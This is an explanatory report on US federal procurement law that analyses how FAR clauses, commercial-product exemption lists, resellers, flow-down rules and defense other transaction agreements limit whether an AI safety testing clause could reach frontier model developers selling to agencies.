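# Commercial-product rules, other transaction agreements and the reach of AI safety clauses in US federal purchasing

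## How federal purchasing rules bind a seller

Federal procurement is the buying of goods and services by agencies of the United States government, the largest buyer in the world. President Trump put the total at nearly $1 trillion a year in Executive Order 14275, *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement* (White House, 2025). The Defense Department spent $456.0 billion on contracts in fiscal year 2023, more than the $303.2 billion spent by all other agencies together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2024). The Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, is the common rulebook for these purchases. It covers how agencies plan a purchase, choose a seller and manage the contract, and it contains the standard contract clauses.

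Agencies now also buy access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Some people who work on AI policy want to use that buying power as leverage. A company that wished to sell to the government would have to test its models for dangerous capabilities, keep a safety framework (a written policy on how it assesses and limits such capabilities) or report incidents. A contract term that makes a sale depend on conduct of this kind is an AI safety clause. An invented example gives the idea:

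> **Example testing clause.** (a) Before first delivering a frontier model under this contract, and before each major update, the Contractor shall test the model for capabilities that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. (b) The Contractor shall give the Contracting Officer a written summary of the methods and results. (c) The Contractor shall report any serious safety incident involving the model within 72 hours. (d) The Contractor shall include this clause in its subcontract with any company that developed the model.

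The contracting officer is the official with authority to sign for the agency. Other versions of the AI safety clause could require more, such as access for government testers before release, or less, such as a signed statement that the company has a safety framework.

### From statute to contract

Statutes rank highest in the system. Congress can bind companies directly. A law that required every developer of a frontier model to test it, for example, would apply even to developers that never sold to an agency. Procurement statutes usually bind companies indirectly. In a 2022 act on conflicts of interest among contractors, Congress gave officials 18 months to revise the FAR and relied on the revised FAR to impose requirements on contractors. Executive orders also bind companies indirectly, because the president directs agencies, which then change what they put in contracts.

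The FAR goes back to a 1979 statute that called for a uniform procurement system. Until then, civilian agencies and the Defense Department had separate regulations, which a federal commission in 1972 called a "burdensome mass and maze." Officials issued the FAR in 1983, and it took effect the next year. The heads of the General Services Administration (GSA), the Defense Department and NASA normally amend it on behalf of the FAR Council. The council is a body of procurement officials that also includes the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy.

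Part 52 of the FAR contains the wording of the standard clauses, and other parts contain the prescriptions, which are instructions on when to use each clause. To adopt the example testing clause, the Council would have to add its text to Part 52 and a prescription to another part. The prescription would determine which contracts include the clause, so even a strict clause would reach few sellers if its prescription were narrow.

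Agency supplements, such as the Defense Department's DFARS and GSA's GSAR, rank below the FAR and add rules and clauses for each agency's own contracts.

None of these layers normally binds the seller. The Congressional Research Service states in the 2025 update of its report that the FAR does not directly regulate contractors and that the contract binds them. The contracting officer puts the clause in the contract, and when the company signs, the clause becomes a promise that the government can enforce. Amendments to the FAR therefore generally apply only to contracts awarded after the amendments take effect. A testing clause issued next year would not apply to a multi-year AI contract signed this year unless the parties modified the contract.

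The FAR also governs only procurement contracts, meaning purchases made with appropriated money for the government's own use. It does not cover grants, cooperative agreements or other transaction agreements. Congress has exempted the Federal Aviation Administration and the US Mint from it.

Some duties bind a seller without appearing in its contract. Agencies can suspend or debar a company (temporarily exclude it from federal contracting) if its principals fail to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes or false claims. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* (2026) that this applies whether or not the contract contains the disclosure clause.

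Courts can also read a missing clause into a contract. Under the Christian doctrine, named after a 1963 case, they do this if the clause was mandatory and expresses a "significant or deeply ingrained strand" of procurement policy, as the law firm Blank Rome puts it in *What Is the Christian Doctrine and Why Should You Care?* The doctrine is meant to keep lower officials from evading policies set at a higher level, whether deliberately or through neglect.

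The Federal Circuit applied the doctrine in *K-Con, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army* (2018). K-Con had two Army contracts for pre-engineered metal buildings. The Army later required performance and payment bonds, which guarantee that a builder will finish the job and pay its suppliers. K-Con blamed that demand for a two-year delay and claimed $116,336.56 in added costs. It lost because the court held that both contracts had included the bond requirement from the day of award.

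Advocates of AI safety clauses should not count on courts to read in a missing clause. The policy behind a new testing clause would be too new to be deeply ingrained, so the government would have to argue that it was significant. A court will also read in a clause only if it is mandatory for the contract in question. If the rules exempt commercial purchases from the clause, the court cannot add it to a commercial contract.

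### Who signs, and who built the model

The company that signs with the agency is the prime contractor, and it need not be the company that made the product. Agencies buy a good deal of software through resellers, which hold a government contract and sell other companies' products under it. A prime contractor may also hire subcontractors or build another firm's model into a larger service.

The FAR does not itself apply to subcontracts. Its terms reach them only through flow-down, where a clause in the prime contract requires the prime contractor to put the same terms in its subcontracts. Not every clause flows down, and the Congressional Research Service says that even when terms do, the government cannot directly enforce those terms against a subcontractor.

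If a reseller signs a contract containing the example testing clause, paragraph (a) places the duty to test on a firm that did not train the model and may see no more of it than any other customer. Without the flow-down in paragraph (d), the clause might never bind the developer. If the developer accepts the flow-down and then fails to test, the agency's claim is against the reseller, which has to pursue the developer itself. If the developer refuses the flow-down, the reseller can sign and risk a breach, or decline the sale.

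### Why Congress made exceptions

Congress deliberately set different rules for two kinds of purchase, commercial products and other transaction agreements. Both matter here because frontier models come from companies with large private markets and little need to accept the government's terms.

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 created separate treatment for commercial products and services, broadly those of a type that sellers also offer to non-government buyers. Before the Act, a company that sold an ordinary product to an agency could face cost disclosures, audits and specifications that no private customer would ask for. Some firms chose not to sell to the government, and the government paid extra for custom-made versions of things it could have bought off the shelf. In the Act, Congress told agencies to prefer commercial products, and it cut back the special laws and clauses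 that applied to their sale.

Courts and the White House still treat that preference as in force. An article in the American Bar Association's *Public Contract Law Journal* contrasts *K-Con* with another 2018 decision, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, in which the same court held the Army to the 1994 Act's commercial preference. The article sees a tension between simpler, more efficient buying in *Palantir* and the protection of the government as sovereign in *K-Con*. An AI safety clause directly raises that tension.

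In April 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) again pressed agencies to buy more commercial products and services. In its memorandum, as quoted in SmallGovCon's *OMB Continues Push for Commercial Products and Services*, OMB noted that the 1994 Act had required a preference for them for decades, and it was disappointed by how little buying had shifted by fiscal year 2024. OMB's *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* also warns agencies against unnecessary cost-reimbursement contracts, because that contract type rules out the FAR's lighter commercial procedures.

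An other transaction agreement, or OT, is a binding agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement, so the FAR and its clauses do not apply to it, though some statutory conditions do. Congress gave the Defense Department authority to use OTs in 1989, at first for research by its advanced research agency, DARPA, and extended it to prototypes in 1993. The purpose was to reach companies with useful technology that would not accept the department's standard accounting, audit and intellectual property terms, and to let the two sides negotiate an agreement that suited the project.

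Both reforms were meant to keep terms like a government-only testing duty from applying automatically. Such a duty may still be wise, but anyone who wants one has to address the reasons for the exemptions rather than treat them as drafting oversights.

### The FAR overhaul

The FAR, the rulebook into which a safety clause would go, is being rewritten. In his order of April 15, 2025, Trump complained that it had grown to more than 2,000 pages, set the policy that it should contain "only provisions required by statute or essential to sound procurement," and gave officials 180 days to act. On May 2, OMB director Vought (2025) laid out two phases in *Overhauling the Federal Acquisition Regulation*: agencies would adopt model text at once, and formal rulemaking with public comment would follow.

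Vought singled out Part 12, which covers commercial purchases, and promised to remove most of its requirements that are not based on statute. He also noted that the Council's members had already eliminated nine clauses elsewhere that went beyond statutory anti-discrimination law, and had cut or changed ten more to remove non-statutory sustainability requirements. Those clauses promoted policy goals through federal contracts without a specific command from Congress, as would an AI safety clause that rested only on executive policy.

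The first phase relied on class deviations. A class deviation is an agency's formal permission to depart from the FAR, or from its own supplement, for a whole category of contracts. In *Deviation Guidance to Support the Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Blum, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2025), the Council asked agencies to issue deviations within 30 days of each release of model text. An agency that copied the text needed no further clearance. An agency that wanted different wording generally had to ask the Council, and could go ahead if the Council did not answer within five business days.

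As a result, most contracting officers no longer use the FAR text in the Code of Federal Regulations. The National Law Review notes that the Council posted its model text on a website and did not publish it in the Federal Register, and the changes took effect agency by agency. In one typical deviation, Manning, the senior procurement executive at the Office of Personnel Management, told staff to follow the model version of Part 26 instead of the codified one until the agency rescinds the deviation or the change is incorporated into the FAR. The Commerce Department (2025) replaced 14 separate memoranda with one deviation covering every revised part, effective January 15, 2026. Nearly all agencies have done something similar.

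A deviation can add or remove a requirement, and it is much quicker than rulemaking. During the overhaul, though, Vought wanted any extra deviations to "focus on deregulation and not creating new regulatory requirements." That instruction discourages agencies from adding a safety clause by deviation, but doesn't rule it out. GSA's clause on large language models, for example, has been in force by class deviation since October 19, 2026.

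Formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026, with four of a planned 12 proposed rules. Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that each proposal has a table listing which of its clauses belong in commercial contracts, which do not, and which flow down to commercial subcontracts. A new safety clause would presumably need an entry in such a table, and that entry could matter more than the clause's wording.

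The June proposals also address how long a clause not required by statute can last. Trump had asked officials only to consider a four-year expiry for such provisions. Vought wrote that they would expire unless the Council renewed them, and the 2025 model text took the same approach. Under the milder proposed rule, each provision would stay in force until a new rulemaking removed it, and the Council would periodically ask the public whether to keep it, at least every four years according to OMB (2026). A safety clause based on policy alone would therefore survive by default, but its supporters would have to defend it at each review.

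On September 18, 2026, the Council proposed four more rules covering 16 parts, including Part 12. Wiley Rein expects the Part 12 changes to be among the most important for contractors, according to its *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Comments closed on October 19. Federal News Network reported in *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) that Kevin Rhodes, who had led the overhaul as head of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, has stayed on in a limited role to help finish it.

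In June, Wiley Rein said final rules were widely expected to take effect in 2026. By mid-October, no final rules had appeared and the last four proposals were still outstanding. None of these appears to have been published by early December. For now, agencies buy AI under the 2025 deviations, and the permanent text could still change.

That leaves room to write a safety clause into the new FAR. But agencies can buy a frontier model as a commercial product, through a reseller, or under an agreement to which the FAR does not apply, so the clause might not reach the way they actually buy these models.

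## The channels through which agencies buy frontier models

Frontier models reach federal employees in four main ways. An agency can order a chatbot from the GSA Schedule, the set of standing contracts from which any agency can buy commercial products. It can use a model through its cloud computing provider, or it may already have one in its licensed office software. The Defense Department can also sign an OT directly with a developer. The table below also lists a fifth route, USAi, a platform on which GSA itself offers AI models to agencies.

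| Channel | Who signs with the government | Whose terms govern | What the agency pays | Rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA Schedule, including OneGov deals | Usually a reseller | Federal clauses in the Schedule contract, plus the developer's license | At first $1 or less per agency; now often a discounted rate for usage | FAR and GSAR, under the rules for commercial purchases |
| USAi | GSA's suppliers sign with GSA | GSA's contracts with those suppliers | A platform fee plus usage | FAR and GSAR, for GSA's own purchases |
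| Cloud provider | The cloud company or a reseller | The cloud contract, plus the provider's terms for the model | Usage, as part of the cloud bill | Usually the FAR's commercial rules |
| Office software | The software company or a reseller | The existing software license | Part of the subscription, or an extra fee | Usually the FAR's commercial rules |
| Defense OT | The developer | The agreement that the two sides negotiate | A negotiated amount | The OT statutes; the FAR does not apply |

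### The Schedule and the OneGov agreements

GSA negotiates a Schedule contract once with each seller, and agencies then place orders under it. The contract contains the federal clauses. The developer's ordinary software license usually comes with the order and applies as far as federal law allows. An AI safety clause in the Schedule contract would therefore cover every agency's orders without each agency having to negotiate its own.

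GSA launched its OneGov initiative in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise, its chatbot for large organizations, for $1 per agency for one year. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the Schedule price had been $191 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

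Other developers followed within weeks. GSA's Anthropic announcement (2025) offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. GSA's Google announcement (2025) set a price of $0.47 per agency for Gemini, and GSA's xAI announcement (2025) set one of $0.42 for Grok. The current terms below come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on November 25, 2026. (GSA now writes "SI," for "super intelligence," where it used to write "AI.")

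| Product | First OneGov price | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | Expired; new deal gives 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 | Expired; new deal gives 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Extended at the same price until February 2027 |
| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | Still in force, until March 2027 |
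| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | In force until March 2027 |

The offers' end dates moved more than once. Carahsoft, a large government software reseller, first advertised the Claude offer as ending on August 10, 2026. By September the end date was September 30, and Anthropic then added another month, as Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. GSA had announced the Gemini offer as valid through 2026, but Carahsoft's *Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov* gave September 30 as the offer's last day. Google later extended it to November 15, and then to February.

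The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GSA describes the OpenAI agreement as a 27-month offer starting on October 1, 2026, with no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also waiving a license fee of $15 per user per month. Anthropic's deal also has no minimum purchase, but *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that usage pricing makes costs hard to predict.

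When an agency paid $1, a developer that refused an AI safety clause would have lost almost no immediate revenue, although it might have lost users and later sales. Under usage pricing, it could lose significant revenue. The new deals also run for more than two years, so a clause adopted in 2027 would apply to them only if GSA changed the underlying Schedule contracts. That is practical because GSA regularly asks Schedule sellers to accept updated terms.

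The company that would have to accept such a change is often a reseller. Agencies could get the $1 Claude offer only through Carahsoft's Schedule contract. Carahsoft also sells Gemini on that contract, and its *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* says the $0.47 price covers 1,000 users, with more at no extra cost. GSA's price list directs buyers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to a reseller, although the new OpenAI agreement also allows direct orders and orders through cloud marketplaces. A testing clause in Carahsoft's contract would therefore need a flow-down provision to bind the developer.

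GSA has already added some terms of its own, including the GSA AI clause. The OpenAI agreement also includes GSA's AI terms and conditions, which are meant to protect government data. The FAR requires almost no clauses for a micro-purchase, such as a $1 order, but clauses like these in the Schedule contract still apply.

GSA can also close this channel to a developer altogether. In early 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump directed agencies to stop using the company's products. GSA removed Anthropic from both USAi and the Schedule, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), and the Treasury, State and Health and Human Services departments confirmed that they were complying. A court blocked enforcement of the directive on March 26, and GSA announced on April 3 that it was restoring Anthropic's products, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *Developments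 in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

The Pentagon did not follow and still designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in September, according to *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has backed the department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. GSA shut the main civilian channel within weeks without using a contract clause. Under a safety policy, the government could in principle use the same power against a developer that refused to test, but the injunction suggests it would need a firmer legal basis than a presidential directive on social media.

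### From order to user at one department

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) went through nearly every stage of this history with Claude. HHS gave all its employees access to Claude in December 2025, two months after giving them ChatGPT. In the email announcing the launch, Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill encouraged staff to use either tool or to "ask both and compare the responses," according to Alder's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*.

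The email did not explain how HHS had bought the service, and neither HHS nor Anthropic told Alder. The terms of the $1 offer make the likely route fairly clear, though:

1. GSA and Anthropic agree on the price, and Carahsoft lists the offer on its Schedule contract.
2. An HHS contracting officer places an order with Carahsoft. The clauses in Carahsoft's contract apply to the order.
3. Carahsoft passes the order to Anthropic, which sets up the service.
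4. HHS connects the service to its own login system, and employees begin to use it.

Carahsoft advertised a "nominal fee of $1," while Wilkinson describes the price as $1 per user. Either way, HHS paid very little to give its whole workforce access to a frontier model. If HHS bought through Carahsoft, it would have had no contract with Anthropic.

In early 2026 HHS cut off its employees' access to Claude, and they learned of it by email, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. One employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, expected the decision to wipe out 18 months of work. The FDA had also built Claude into its own chatbot, Elsa, which it began moving to Gemini.

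HHS must have restored Claude by October 19, when it published a notice about continuing "the existing Claude deployment." The $1 offer was about to end, and HHS planned to give Anthropic a short-term award without competition. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who doubted that such general services justified skipping competition. She thought the notice looked like an admission that HHS had become dependent on Claude.

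A direct award to Anthropic would solve one problem for a safety clause, because the company that trained the model would have signed the contract itself. But HHS would be in a poor position to insist on the clause. It had just announced publicly that no other product would meet its needs, so a threat to buy elsewhere would not be very convincing.

HHS would have more bargaining power in its next competition, in which it plans to set up blanket purchase agreements (standing arrangements for repeat orders) with several suppliers of frontier models. It could ask every bidder to accept the same safety terms, as far as the rules on commercial purchases allowed, before its staff came to depend on the winners.

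### Cloud providers and office software

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and sell access to frontier models, including some that other companies developed. An agency with a cloud contract may be able to start using a model without a separate purchase.

This can put two companies between the agency and the developer. The National Institutes of Health planned to buy six months of Amazon cloud services from a reseller called GovPlace, according to NIH's *AWS Cloud Services Bridge Contract*. That purchase was for general computing, but an agency could get access to an AI model the same way. The agency would contract with the reseller, the reseller with Amazon, and Amazon with the developer.

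The example testing clause would fail here because paragraph (d) covers only a subcontract with the developer, and GovPlace, which deals with Amazon, would have none. A workable clause would have to pass through every contract in the chain, and Amazon would have to agree to put a government term into its contract with the developer.

One existing requirement for cloud services avoids this problem. GSA tells agencies that cloud providers must have, or be in the process of getting, authorization under FedRAMP, the government's security review program for cloud services. The authorization belongs to the service, so it counts no matter which reseller signs the contract.

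Office software raises a different problem because an agency can sign for a suite and receive new AI features later through an ordinary update. The contracting officer then has no new contract in which to put a safety clause. Google, for example, builds Gemini features into Workspace, its suite of email and document tools. MeriTalk reported that GSA negotiated a temporary 71% discount on the Schedule price of Workspace in 2025, months before it announced the separate Gemini deal. GSA reminds agencies that they may already have AI through their existing tools or cloud platforms.

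USAi has the simplest structure of these indirect channels. GSA stands between the agencies and the suppliers, so one clause in GSA's own contracts could cover every agency on the platform. USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of usage, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). Agencies can still buy the same models elsewhere, so a clause limited to USAi would be easy to avoid.

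### Defense agreements

The Defense Department can buy models through any of the channels above, and the FAR applies when it does. It can also use an OT. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed an OT with Anthropic, one of several defense agreements with frontier developers that year. The terms of military use later led to the dispute with the company. The department's announcement, reproduced in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* (2025), valued the agreement at $200 million. Anthropic was to develop prototypes for both "warfighting and enterprise domains."

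Here the developer signed directly with the department, which is the relationship a safety clause requires. But an OT contains no FAR clauses, so the department would have had to ask for testing in the negotiation. The same department could order the same company's chatbot from the Schedule and receive all the clauses in the Schedule contract, so the rules depend on which instrument it chooses, even when the model is identical.

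### What the spending data can show

There appears to be no public breakdown of federal AI purchases by channel, so it is impossible to say from public data what share of them a FAR clause would reach.

The largest published figure is the roughly $1.4 billion that GSA says its OneGov AI agreements have saved. GSA also says the agreements have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The savings come to $400 per employee, or about two years of ChatGPT Enterprise at its old Schedule price. GSA's announcement does not explain how it calculated the savings. If GSA compared the nominal prices with list prices, the total includes savings on many subscriptions that agencies would never have bought at full price. The announcement does suggest that the Schedule reaches a great many users. OpenAI reports that more than 1 million government employees already have access to ChatGPT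 through its existing agreements.

Most of this use does not appear in spending records. A department can give a chatbot to its whole staff for $1, and agencies generally do not have to report such micro-purchases individually. Ranking the channels by dollars would therefore understate the importance of the OneGov deals of 2025.

Resellers make the records harder to read. HHS bought $691,303 worth of Salesforce business software in 2026, and HigherGov's *Salesforce Annual Software Licenses and Support* (2026) lists the reseller Carahsoft as the recipient of the award. The entry has no industry or product code, though its title names Salesforce. An entry for a large cloud contract may not show that an agency used the contract to access an AI model.

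The total for OTs depends on whether one counts announced values or initial commitments. The Anthropic agreement had an announced value of $200 million, about 100 times the $1,999,998 that the department committed when it signed. Agencies also leave classified purchases out of the public data, so an unknown amount of defense and intelligence work is missing from that data.

The move to usage pricing should make Schedule purchases easier to see, because agencies now pay substantial sums for heavy use. Models bought through a cloud marketplace will probably remain hidden in the cloud bill.

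## The lists of laws that do not apply to commercial purchases

Under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, procurement officials keep lists of laws that do not apply to commercial purchases, and new procurement laws go on these lists by default. Agencies usually buy chatbots and cloud services under the commercial rules. If Congress passed a law that let agencies buy frontier models only from companies that test them, it might therefore not apply to an ordinary order for ChatGPT.

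### How a law gets on the list

The main provision is section 1906 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, usually written 41 U.S.C. 1906. A law that is properly on its list does not apply when an agency buys commercial products or services. A law that is missing from the list applies as usual, even if officials ought to have listed it. FindLaw reproduces the full section, which comes down to four questions about any new law:

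1. Does the law set policies, procedures, requirements or restrictions for federal procurement? The FAR Council decides this. A law that required every frontier developer to test its models would not count, because it would bind companies whether or not they sold to the government.
2. Does the law provide for criminal or civil penalties? If it does, the Council cannot list it, and it applies to commercial purchases.
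3. Does the law refer specifically to section 1906 and state that it applies to commercial purchases notwithstanding that section? If it does, the Council again cannot list it.
4. Did Congress pass the law after October 13, 1994? If so, and if neither exception applies, the Council must list it unless the Council determines in writing that exempting commercial purchases would not be in the government's best interest.

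The default therefore favors the seller, because the Council has to act and explain its reasons in writing to keep a new procurement law in force for commercial purchases. Section 1906 has no criteria for deciding what is in the government's best interest. The Council could reasonably find that agencies need tested models whether or not the models are commercial products. But it has spent much of the past two years cutting requirements from the FAR, so supporters of a testing law could not count on it to keep that law in force for commercial purchases.

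If the Council does nothing, the law stays off the list and continues to apply, but anyone can petition the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy, who heads the White House office that sits on the Council. The Administrator must then add the law to the list unless the Council makes its written determination within 60 days of receiving the petition. A software trade association could use this procedure against a new testing law. Supporters of the law have no matching right, because a petition can only add laws to the list.

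### Subcontracts and resellers

Section 1906 requires a separate list for subcontracts, with a separate written determination, so the Council could keep applying a testing law to prime contracts while exempting subcontracts. In that case, if an agency bought Claude through Carahsoft, the law would bind the reseller but not the developer.

Congress partly anticipated this by making the subcontract exemption unavailable when the prime contractor is reselling or distributing another company's commercial products "without adding value." *Subpart 12.5*, the FAR's original text on the lists, explains that this limit is meant to stop companies from setting up unusual arrangements solely for government sales. A company that only passed on orders would fit the "without adding value" description fairly well. A reseller that also helped agencies with installation or training could argue that it added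 value, and section 1906 does not define the phrase.

The agreement with the developer may not be a subcontract at all. Section 1906 counts transfers between divisions of one company as subcontracts, so a developer could not avoid having a subcontract by selling through its own government subsidiary. The section excludes agreements to supply commodities for many contracts, with the government and with others, when nobody can tie the supplies to a particular contract. A cloud company's standing agreement to offer a developer's model to all its customers looks much like this, although it is unclear whether access to a model is a "commodity."

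### Off-the-shelf products

Section 1907 creates another list for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items, which the government buys in the same form as the public. Every COTS item is also a commercial product, so the laws on the section 1906 lists do not apply to its purchase either.

The Administrator alone decides what goes on the COTS list, and section 1907, the U.S. Code's *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercially available off-the-shelf items*, has no petition procedure. If a law imposes requirements on sellers that are unique to the federal government, the Administrator must list it or determine in writing that an exemption would not be in the government's best interest. A duty to test a model before selling it to an agency would presumably be such a requirement unless private customers asked for the same thing.

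The Administrator also cannot list laws with criminal or civil penalties, or laws with an express override that names section 1907 and COTS items. If a law's override named only section 1906, the Council could not list that law, but the Administrator still could.

### What officials have listed

The lists are short. The government's web page, *Inapplicable Laws*, has 14 entries for commercial contracts, 13 for commercial subcontracts and four for COTS items, as well as a list for small purchases. The Defense Department kept lists of its own for laws that apply only to defense contracts, in *Subpart 212.5*, of the DFARS. Some of the entries show what commercial sellers have avoided:

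| Law | What it would have required | Exempt purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-Free Workplace Act | The contractor bans drugs at work and runs an awareness program | Commercial contracts and subcontracts |
| Veterans' employment reporting | Agencies refuse contracts to companies that have not filed a required report on the veterans they employ | Commercial contracts |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) access to employees | The contractor lets Congress's audit office interview its staff about the contract | Commercial contracts |
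| Anti-trafficking compliance plan | The contractor keeps a plan to prevent human trafficking and certifies it | COTS items |
| Work in China | The contractor discloses its use of workers in China | Defense commercial contracts and subcontracts |
| Cyber incident reporting | The contractor reports certain attacks on its networks | Defense COTS items |

The entries on trafficking and cyber incidents are the most relevant to AI. A compliance plan that a company writes and certifies is much like a safety framework, and a duty to report cyber incidents is much like paragraph (c) of the example testing clause. Officials exempted off-the-shelf products from both requirements, although most people would consider both subjects important. In 2024 the Defense Department also exempted contracts solely for COTS items from its standard clause on protecting defense information and reporting cyber incidents,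 according to the Federal Register. Officials could easily exempt off-the-shelf products from an AI testing law too if it had no override.

The China entry shows that a law can be put on the lists even when its subject is important. Congress passed the disclosure requirement in December 2021 as part of a defense authorization act, when both parties were worried about Chinese access to American technology. The department still put it on the lists for commercial contracts and subcontracts.

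Some entries exempt commercial purchases from only part of a law. For example, a commercial seller does not have to certify that it has stayed out of activities that violate arms control agreements, but the rest of that law still applies. The Council chose some of the entries, but *Subpart 12.5* also covers laws that Congress itself amended to exempt commercial purchases.

The list for contracts has only 14 entries after three decades, so the default may be weaker in practice than on paper. Many procurement laws still apply to commercial sellers, in some cases because officials determined in writing that they should. Officials did this for section 889, the ban on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment. The lists do not show how often officials have done so.

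### From the FAR to a web page

Until the overhaul, the lists were in the FAR, at sections 12.503 to 12.505. *Part 12* (2025), a comparison of the old and new versions, shows that the model text replaces them with a new paragraph, 12.001(e), which links to the *Inapplicable Laws* page.

The move from the FAR to the web page did not change which laws are listed as inapplicable to contracts, subcontracts and COTS items. The web page does leave out a few laws, including the one on cost accounting standards, that the old text described as modified for commercial purchases rather than inapplicable.

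Section 1906 poses a legal difficulty because it requires the FAR to "include" the list, and a law becomes inapplicable only if it is properly listed. This hardly matters for now, because the agencies adopted the model text only by class deviation and *Applicability of certain laws to Executive agency contracts* (2025) still shows the old list at 12.503. The existing exemptions therefore have a sound basis.

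That could change if the final rule deletes the old lists and keeps only the link. The government would then have to argue that a web page is part of the FAR because the FAR refers to it. The argument seems good enough for laws the Council already listed through rulemaking. It would be weaker for a law that officials later added to the page without rulemaking, since anyone trying to enforce that law could answer that the FAR itself never listed it.

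Contracting officers probably won't notice any of this, because they work from the clause prescriptions. Under the old system, the Council listed a law and also rewrote the prescription for the matching clause to keep it out of commercial contracts. Supporters of a testing law would need to watch both steps, because a law could stay off the list and still have little effect if the Council wrote a prescription that left out commercial purchases.

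### The Defense Department's new approach

A separate statute, section 3452 of title 10, exempts the Defense Department's commercial contracts from any law on the government-wide lists. It also used to require similar lists of defense-only statutes and clauses that did not apply to commercial purchases.

Section 1821 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, reversed this. The DFARS must now list the defense-unique clauses that *may* apply. The amended U.S. Code section, *Relationship of other provisions of law to procurement of commercial products*, requires separate lists for commercial contracts, commercial subcontracts and COTS items.

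The lists for contracts and subcontracts must include certain clauses, such as those that carry out a ban on certain semiconductors, a ban on dealing with certain Chinese military companies, and any statute that names section 3452 and overrides it. The department has a good deal of freedom to add other clauses based on "laws, executive orders, or acquisition policies," and it does not have to make a finding about the government's best interest.

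This could help or hurt an AI safety clause, depending on who runs the department. A secretary who wanted testing could list a clause based on policy alone, while one who opposed it could leave the clause off without explanation, even if it implemented a law, unless that law named section 3452. A 2016 provision also discourages policy-based clauses. It requires the department, as far as practicable, to keep clauses out of commercial contracts unless they carry out applicable laws or executive orders or match standard commercial practice. The provision still appears in the notes to section 3452 in a September 2026 copy of the U.S. Code.

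Section 1824 of the same act bars the department from requiring a clause to flow down to a commercial subcontract unless the clause is on the section 1821 lists or the statute requires the lists to include it. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on required flowdown of contract clauses to subcontractors* limits this ban to subcontracts signed after the department first publishes the lists in the DFARS.

A further ban, to which the delay does not apply, covers "other supply agreements." Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that Congress defined the term by pointing to section 3452, which contains no such definition. Congress probably meant agreements to supply products or services for many contracts at once, which section 3452 excludes from its definition of a subcontract. If so, the ban could cover a cloud company's standing agreement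 with an AI developer. The department could put a testing clause in its contract with the cloud company but could not require the company to pass it on to the developer, unless the statute requires the lists to include that clause.

*Briefing Papers* also suggests that an under secretary could keep a clause in subcontracts by making a written determination. The amended section 3452 does not give that power, so the suggestion seems to be based on the old version.

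### How far the department has got

The Department of War issued new commercial rules on the day Trump signed the act, but they do not appear to carry out section 1821. *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, a class deviation in force since February 1, 2026, contains tables of clauses for commercial contracts. These are close to what Congress asked for, but they cover solicitations and contracts, while Congress also wanted lists for subcontracts and COTS items. The memorandum cites two executive orders and OMB's overhaul guidance as its basis and does not mention section 1821.

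For eight of the 32 clauses in the main table, the department gives a source other than a statute. One of the eight requires contractors to meet a cybersecurity certification standard, and its stated source is the department's own cyber standards. The department is evidently willing to put a demanding requirement of its own into commercial contracts when it considers the subject important enough.

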